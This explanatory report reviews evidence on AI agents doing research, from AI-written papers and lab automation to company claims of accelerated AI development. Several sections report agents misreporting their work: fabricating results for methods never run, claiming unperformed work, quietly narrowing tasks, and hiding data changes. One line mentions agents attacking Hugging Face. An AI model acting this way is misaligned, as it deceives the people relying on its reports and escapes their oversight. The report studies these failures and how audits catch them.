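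The graders may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The traits reviewer remarked privately that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were plainly poor, and they have released much of the material so that other experts can judge. Their reply is fair for the worst faults, since a circular measure would weaken anyone's paper, but it is less convincing for the significance scores, which depend more on the grader's taste.

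Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether to call the main problem a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early idea.

A better scaffold might have helped. A bug in OpenClaw forced the traits agent to restart its session five times and the TabPFN agent 14 times, and each restart lost some context. But the two papers had similar faults despite the different number of restarts, and the repeat in Codex avoided the bug. Before the main runs, the team had asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold using the pilot logs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and these did little good.

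Nobody gave a researcher the same task, so the study doesn't show that a person would have done better than the agents in six days. The original authors took months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents were given only one question from each paper, that the original authors helped set the budgets, and that much of the money went unspent. This makes it unlikely that a larger budget would have fixed the agents' papers. The agents also had no option to report failure without writing a paper, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results.

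The models Kirgis and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. They plan further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, though Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Results for newer models come from studies with other designs.

### More papers and newer models

In their main study, Zhang and colleagues had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. Their scaffold, ResearchArena, gives an agent a topic and short guidelines, and the agent does the rest. The papers cost about $9 each. The Stanford tool first scored each paper from the manuscript alone. Then all three agents reviewed it with access to the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues inspected everything themselves.

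| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper contradicts its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

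When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to ICLR. When reviewers could also see the code and logs, scores fell overall and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so part of the overall drop may be due to the second group being stricter. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

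The agents failed in different ways. Codex planned few experiments and often called its work a pilot study, so its papers were mostly honest but thin. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments as Codex, spent the least time on them, and sometimes reported results for comparison methods it had never run. Faster GPUs didn't help when Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the study with Codex. The models date from early 2026 or before, and $9 a paper is a small budget, so the study is better evidence about cheap mass production than about the best that agents can do.

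ResearchGym avoids the problem of finding good reviewers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its agents try to develop new methods for problems taken from five recent papers, without seeing the original methods, and code-based tests score the results. It is therefore closer to the automatically scored tasks in the previous section than to a test of judgement.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests newer models on real open problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The topics range from quantum computing to plasma physics, and all the experiments run on a computer. About half of the projects have no single number to improve; the goal of one is to find where a theory of plasma stops making correct predictions. The scientists also set the conditions that a successful paper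 must meet, and the agents could read these in advance.

Nine agents wrote 135 papers with no time limit, averaging about 14 hours per paper. None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, these papers claimed work that the agent hadn't done, described methods that didn't match the code, or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. Lee and colleagues also saw agents check their own work too leniently, backtrack too little and quietly reduce the scope of the task, much as in the shadow runs.

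These results are probably somewhat too harsh, because a single failed item fails the whole paper. If an agent had a 97% chance of satisfying each item on a 30-item check, independently, it would pass only 40% of the time (0.97³⁰). On the other hand, the scientists had already removed much of the difficulty of open-ended research by choosing the direction and stating what success would require. GPT-6 Astra was both the grader and the agent that did best on integrity, so its lead needs confirmation from another judge.

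In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose its own question. He gave GPT-6.1 Sol a broad hint towards social problems and public data, had a second model criticise its candidate questions, and had a third review the draft and rerun the analysis. All five runs produced a finished paper without human advice on the research, and Fujimura reports every one. With only five runs, the true completion rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level, but they read only the manuscripts, the kind of review that proved weak in ResearchArena.

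His 13 development runs show more about how agents choose questions. With the field set to computer science, one agent proposed 15 questions, seven of them about storage, compression and similar limits that the instructions had imposed on the run itself. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence about social problems, 14 of the next 15 questions were about social problems. A person still has a large influence on what such an agent studies, even by writing only a sentence or two.

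### Misconduct that the paper doesn't reveal

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) looked directly for research misconduct by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the version that wrote the workshop paper. It used an invented task to prevent the systems from relying on published results. The system has to develop a method that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. For example, the rule might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

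To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of those answers wrong. A method that had learned the true rule would then score at most 80% or 70%. Neither system beat these limits consistently enough to suggest cheating. But both often used only part of the data, or generated their own, without saying so in their papers. This made some of the reported scores too high.

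Luo and colleagues also tested for selective reporting. Each system chose among five versions of a project that differed in how well they did on the development data. The choice should ignore the final test scores. When the researchers reversed those scores so that the worst version appeared to be the best, the rate at which Agent Laboratory picked the truly best version fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst version nearly half the time.

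This happened because the component that makes the choice in both systems has access to the final test scores. Developers could remove that access, so this result is evidence of poor design more than of a tendency in language models to deceive.

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, about a talk Shah gave in Vancouver, uses stronger words than the published paper. It reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. In the paper, "dataset fabrication" means replacing, cutting down or generating data without clearly disclosing it. That is serious, but different from reporting an experiment that never took place, as Kimi Code did in ResearchArena.

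In the shadow runs, Kirgis and colleagues read the code and raw model output and found no results that an agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its paper more convincing. The agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative ones. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each error.

This seems to conflict with the findings of Lee and colleagues, since Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow runs, failed their integrity check on all 15 problems. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams applied different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception, while Lee and colleagues also failed papers for careless mismatches between the text and the work. The shadow paper on TabPFN might have failed that check too, because its reviewer found that the main text and an appendix described different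 rules for raising the alarm.

Whether the cause is deception or carelessness, these problems are hard to find in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues built an automated auditor and tested it on an equal mix of flawed and sound projects, where guessing would be right half the time. The auditor was right 53.7% of the time when given only the paper, and 81.5% when also given the code and logs. They had planted some of the flaws and written rules for detecting each kind, so the auditor would probably do worse on flaws they hadn't anticipated.

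Developers of both systems told Science, as quoted by NDTV, that people should oversee such tools and not simply publish their output. But a supervisor who reads only the finished paper is in much the same position as the auditor without the logs.

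## How far does automation reach in the natural sciences?

The experiments in the last two sections all ran on computers. Most natural science also needs someone to grow cells, mix chemicals or operate an instrument, and a result can take weeks. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that do part of this work, Robin from the non-profit FutureHouse and Co-Scientist from Google. Both have proposed new uses for existing drugs. According to Nature Asia, both teams say a scientist would always be in the loop.

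| Stage | Robin, on an eye disease | Co-Scientist, on leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Question | People named the disease | People chose the disease and supplied a list of approved drugs |
| Literature | Agents | Agents |
| Hypothesis | Agents ranked 30 drugs; people tested the top five | Agents ranked the drugs; oncologists picked five of the top 30 |
| Experiment | People | People |
| Analysis | An agent, with instructions that experts had refined | People |
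| Interpretation | Agents suggested the next experiment and more drugs; people decided when to stop | People, with suggestions from Co-Scientist about which patients might benefit |

### Robin's eye drug

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, describes a search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The researchers typed in the name of the disease. Robin's agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, each with a laboratory test. Another language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help the cells that support the retina swallow and clear away debris. The agents then reviewed about 400 papers on that process and proposed 30 drugs.

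People had more influence on these choices than the table shows. Experts had compared pairs of Robin's drug proposals, and the team used their preferences to write the judging model's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judging model's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than double the number expected by chance. In the laboratory, Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had them available.

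One of the first five drugs, Y-27632, helped cells clear debris. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on and proposed more drugs, of which the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 helps retinal cells that clear debris poorly, so Robin's contribution was to connect that result with this disease. Such connections can be valuable. Biologists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib works by 2010, but took another ten years to find that it also protects hearing.

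Robin had little freedom in how it worked. Its agents called their tools in almost the same order every time, so the team replaced that part with a fixed program. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Nature* version adds tests in human retinal cells and a second drug candidate, KL001. Neither result shows that a drug helps patients, because showing that would take clinical trials.

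### From 30 drugs to three

Co-Scientist runs several agents on Google's Gemini model. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. The system then revises the better ones and repeats the process. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, and chose acute myeloid leukaemia for laboratory tests.

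Oncologists selected five of the 30 highest-ranked drugs, preferring those that act on several of the processes behind relapse. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The other two had little or no effect.

With only five drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at 95% confidence. The rate also measures Co-Scientist and the oncologists together, and the oncologists might have picked well even from an unranked list. Not all the ideas were new. Binimetinib had limited effect on its own in an earlier trial in leukaemia patients, although Co-Scientist suggested using it at an earlier stage of treatment.

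Measuring what Co-Scientist added would require testing drugs chosen by other methods on the same cells. Specialised programs for choosing such drugs have existed for years, including some that look for drugs whose effects on gene activity are opposite to the disease's. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist with general language models and with experts' best guesses, but not with these programs.

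Co-Scientist was only slightly ahead of language models when experts judged the results. The experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 research problems without knowing which system had produced it. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, while a system ranked at random would average 2.5. Its lead was clearer in the Elo ratings, which come from its own automated tournament.

In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, without human feedback during the search. Experts again chose three for testing, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a non-cancerous line needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would harm the non-cancerous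 cells more.

Co-Scientist also suggested treatments for liver scarring. According to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, two of the three types of drug it recommended worked in laboratory-grown liver tissue. Here too, experts chose which of its top-ranked ideas to pursue.

### Was the discovery new?

Co-Scientist's most publicised result was an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. In two days, the system produced the hypothesis that they take tails from different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already reached the same conclusion but had not yet published it. However, some of them had reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages, so part of the answer was already in print. The researchers had also given Co-Scientist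 a question they knew had an interesting answer.

A dispute that began in September 2026 raises the same problem more sharply. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that agents running on Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in phages, though nobody yet knows what it does. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to study more closely. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents were prompted to find "interesting new examples". One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside an unusual reverse transcriptase gene, which resembles the natural system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic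 says its scientists only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. His account appears in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. He first found the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised filed a patent covering them in 2023. He says his group identified the associated RNA genes more than a year before the announcement, using the public dataset that Claude's agents later used. The group had not published this, but had shared a draft manuscript and other findings with Claude while using it for writing and coding. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on that material, and doubts that the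 agents could otherwise have found such rare systems so quickly, but he accepts that it could be a coincidence.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic also acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and says Claude's contribution was the repeating pattern beside it.

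Mestre has good evidence that his group was first. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had known about the systems for years. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nothing had been published. No public evidence shows that Mestre's work influenced Claude. The agents' full logs would help, but a model can follow a lead from its training without stating its source. Records of the training data, which only Anthropic has, would be better evidence.

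If Claude's agents worked independently, they repeated in 21 hours a finding that specialists considered worth years of study. That would be strong evidence of their ability to search, even though the finding was not new. The result is much weaker evidence of what they could find alone if they had help from Mestre's drafts.

### Analysing the data

Analysis seems easier to automate than laboratory work because it only needs a computer, but the data often allow several reasonable answers. In Robin's second round of drugs, its analysis agent calculated that ripasudil had increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. That difference could determine whether a drug is worth pursuing. The reason for it is unclear, because Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar except for a background correction, which they say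 was minimal.

They also found that the agent's results varied between runs on the same data. Robin can therefore run ten analyses and combine them, but as with voting, this doesn't remove errors that most of the runs share.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied such choices in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* by having agents reproduce published astronomy papers. In one of these papers, Hans-Walter Rix and colleagues (2022) measured how widely a population of old stars is spread around the centre of the Milky Way. The agents confirmed the main finding, that the stars are concentrated towards the centre, but couldn't match the numbers. They got nearly 30,000 stars by following the paper's stated method, whereas Rix and colleagues had used 18,000 to 20,000.

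Wang and colleagues then listed three choices that the paper had not fully specified. There were three ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the region near the galaxy's plane, and the option of correcting a small bias in the distance measurements. They ran all 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2). The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, compared with a published value of about 2.70. (A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years.)

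One combination matched the published value, but that is weak evidence that it was the original method. Twelve values across that range are on average 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so one of them would probably have come close by chance.

The agents missed the bias correction, for example. Astronomers calculate a star's distance in kiloparsecs by dividing 1 by its parallax, a tiny apparent shift in position measured in thousandths of an arcsecond. A star with a measured parallax of 0.125 seems to be 8 kiloparsecs away, but adding the correction of 0.02 that Rix and colleagues mention gives 1/0.145, or 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read about the correction in the paper, but they didn't recognise that it mattered for the later calculation until they saw its effect in the 12 results.

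Gaps in the original papers explain some of the failures. Wang and colleagues also had agents examine 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and a human expert reviewed the problems they found. Eleven of the papers left out at least one choice that a reader would need to reproduce the published number. An astronomer might have made the right choices from experience, but the study didn't test astronomers on the same task. The preprint leaves the names of the models and the number of runs blank, so readers can't tell from it whether the newest models would do better.

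Agents also make different choices when they plan an analysis. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), an agent running on Claude Fable 5 planned the analysis of the same experiment 30 times. The plans shared a core of physical models and methods but differed in the rest. For two experiments, the similarity scores were 0.61 and 0.86 for the models, and 0.66 and 0.68 for the methods. Some variation is useful at this stage because comparing plans can show how much a conclusion depends on the method, but a laboratory that runs the agent only once won't see the variation.

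Ordinary software can remove some of the errors. In a June 2026 article on Anthropic's website, Luebbert describes agents that had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When her team gave the agents a conventional program made for that database, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

### Work that needs hands

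Laboratory robots are older than language models. Luo and colleagues mention the Robot Scientist, built by Ross King and colleagues, which formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. A later version, Adam, could run growth experiments for days, and a technician only had to add supplies and remove waste. Adam worked because its experiments all grew the same kind of cells in the same kind of plastic plate.

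Language models make it easier to give such machines new tasks. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* lists several such systems, including Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's similarly named system. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues reported that Coscientist, running on GPT-4, had planned two well-known types of chemical reaction and written the code for a robot that measured out the liquids. People made none of the decisions but had to carry the plates between machines.

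At A-Lab, in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robot arms moved samples between stations that mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had carried out the physical work, but in their view the automated analysis had misidentified many of the products, which were known compounds.

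Protein design suits this kind of automation better because many designs can go through the same test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 target molecules and succeeded for 14. Anthropic reported the result itself, but two outside laboratories did the testing. Adaptyv Bio, which runs an automated laboratory, describes a process in which a general model plans the work, specialised programs help design the proteins, and machines measure the results.

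Robin's experiments would be harder to automate. After the cells covered the bottom of their dishes, they had to grow for another week. Then somebody had to add the drugs and beads, detach the cells, wash them and run them through an instrument. A robot could do each of these steps if somebody set it up and specified every volume and time. Robin produces only an outline, so a person still has to turn it into exact instructions. People also have to step in when equipment breaks or a sample looks wrong in a way that no sensor measures.

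An AI system could also reduce the need for skilled laboratory workers by guiding unskilled ones. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. About half could use that year's language models during a series of biology laboratory tasks, and the rest had only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without.

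With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of about nine percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of about six. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial measured help to people, not automation, so it provides little evidence about what a robot could do with the same models. It does suggest that good written advice from 2025 models was a poor substitute for hands-on laboratory practice.

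## How much research work have AI companies handed over, and has research sped up?

AI research consists mostly of writing code, running experiments on large computers and interpreting the results, none of which requires handling physical materials. Researchers at AI companies also get the newest models before anyone else. If agents have taken over much research anywhere, it should be at these companies.

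Three of these companies publish figures on this. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the most detailed ones. Anthropic gave its figure in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, and The Decoder reported Google's in *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

| Company | What it counts | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
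| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete on their own | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Google | New code that AI generates and people then review | 25% (October 2024) | 75% (2026) |

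These percentages can't be used to rank the companies because each is a share of something different. OpenAI's are success rates among the tasks researchers gave to agents. If researchers delegated 30% of their work and agents completed 46% of that without help, agents would have done about 14% of the work. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its AI research and development, which is closer to what outsiders want to know. But Claude "leads" this work under human supervision, so much of it may still be augmentation. Google's figure counts as augmentation by definition because a person reviews the code.

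### How OpenAI gets its numbers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the first report in the series, explains the method. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Excluding them can change the measured success rate considerably. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

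Agents' success rates differ greatly by type of work. In the November report, agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments that models train in.

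These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because the average can rise without any improvement in the agents. If researchers delegated only serving code, the success rate would be 25%, but if 39% of the requests were for monitoring instead, the same agents would succeed 46% of the time. OpenAI warns that such a change may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI's September report had found notable growth in monitoring and technical help since January. The trend could also understate the agents' improvement, since researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks.

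In September OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even in October, agents finished only about a third of such tasks alone. The announcement is therefore a claim about capability, and people who give the system several days of work should expect to intervene.

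People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

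This fits *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which found that agents did the engineering well but judged evidence poorly. OpenAI's researchers also complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. But one of them had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Why outsiders can't check the shares

Nobody outside the companies has published a check of OpenAI's 46% or Anthropic's 26%. Checking them would require the records of what researchers asked for and what the agents did, and those records contain many trade secrets. Anthropic used its own models to rate AI's contribution. If those models overrate it, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal the error.

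Outside experts could estimate a share of 26% to within about six percentage points by grading a random sample of only 200 pieces of work. They would first need to agree with Anthropic on what counts as leading, because a person who picks the question and approves the result could reasonably claim to have led the work too.

An earlier review shows why such checks are worthwhile. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

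### More activity, but how much more research?

In October, the average OpenAI researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, up from about $600 in mid-August. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

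None of these figures measures how much research gets done, because an agent adds to the total even when it runs all night on a bad idea or repeats its own mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about an earlier figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, since OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. The number of experiments per researcher is a slightly better measure. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

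Asking researchers what they would give up to keep their agents is more informative. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount for three months. When a separate question asked about computing power, the median was 30%. Someone who would accept the first trade believes that 60 people with agents achieve at least as much as 100 without them, which implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). But the question is hypothetical, and there is good evidence that people misjudge how much agents help them.

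METR (2025) ran a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. METR also ran an agent on a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

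The slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much. In a follow-up that METR started in August 2025, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant (METR, 2026). *METR Adjusts Developer Productivity Experiment Design Due to Unreliable AI Impact Data* (ej88) summarises why METR then changed the experiment. Many developers were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were probably missing, and the true speed-up was probably larger. It has become difficult to run a fair trial because so few developers will accept being in the control group.

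Records of finished software avoid that problem. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A release is not a research result, and downloads depend on demand as well as quality. Still, the much smaller rise in releases suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

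### What happens when only part of the work gets faster

A gap like this is to be expected when AI speeds up one part of a job and leaves the rest alone. Computer engineers know the relation as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the working time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If 80% of the work became ten times as fast, the total time would fall to 20% + 8% = 28% of the original, and research would go about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only 5 times as fast, because the other 20% would still take as long as before.

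Both calculations assume that the shares measure working time. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, and an hour that a person spends choosing an experiment may not count the same as an hour of routine analysis. The assumption is much less plausible for shares of code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic put Claude's share of its code at 80% in June. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI removed 80% of that time, research would go only 1.3 times as fast.

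Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps follow one another and that people keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, when experiments take less time, different ones become worth running. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents have cut the time to test some experimental tools at OpenAI from several days to one. A team that can build a test in a day may try ten designs instead of two and find a better one, a gain that Amdahl's law doesn't count.

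The gain is also reduced because people have to check what the agents produce, and Anthropic says human code review has become its bottleneck. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the increase accelerated after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Some of that work would have been worthwhile anyway, but some of it is needed only because agents have been given more to do.

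Computing power may be the hardest limit to remove. In August OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra, and the number of chips allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other experiments took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently already had more experiments in mind than they had chips to run them on, and faster coding adds to that backlog.

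### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

The best evidence on output comes from METR's second review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's 5 November report on the review at length.

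METR relied publicly on an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

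Anthropic had previously found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR reviewed the company's August risk report and thought the public version understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR checked whether something other than AI could explain the faster progress. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

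Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial of developers shows why. But 12-fold gains on some tasks would be compatible with the company working twice as fast overall. By Amdahl's law, that would happen if the gains applied to 55% of its working time and the rest did not change.

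The doubling itself is open to doubt for several reasons. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI systems improve fastest, and METR accepts that the index may exaggerate real progress. The pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That can be true even if METR is right about training compute, because companies also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

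Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the speed-up is real, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies give it model access and free usage.

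OpenAI's index shows much less acceleration. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the whole frontier since late 2024. That is only 1.17 times as fast, and the two indexes use different benchmarks. But most of the growth in agent use came after May, so a 14-month average could hide a recent speedup. If OpenAI had advanced at 14 points a year until May and about 21 since, the average would also be 16.4. The data are therefore consistent with progress being 1.5 times as fast since the spring, but they don't show that it was.

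### Do the gains compound?

A company that doubles its research pace once and stays there makes twice as much progress in the same time. The more dramatic forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better models speed up research and faster research produces still better models sooner.

AI progress accelerates only if each generation of models speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a new generation, and each generation makes research 30% faster. If each also takes 20% more research than the one before, the next will arrive after 12 × 1.2/1.3 = 11.1 months and the one after that in 10.2. If each takes 40% more research, the next two will take 12.9 and 13.9 months, so progress slows down even though AI helps more with each generation. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham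 discuss a paper that models whether feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself.

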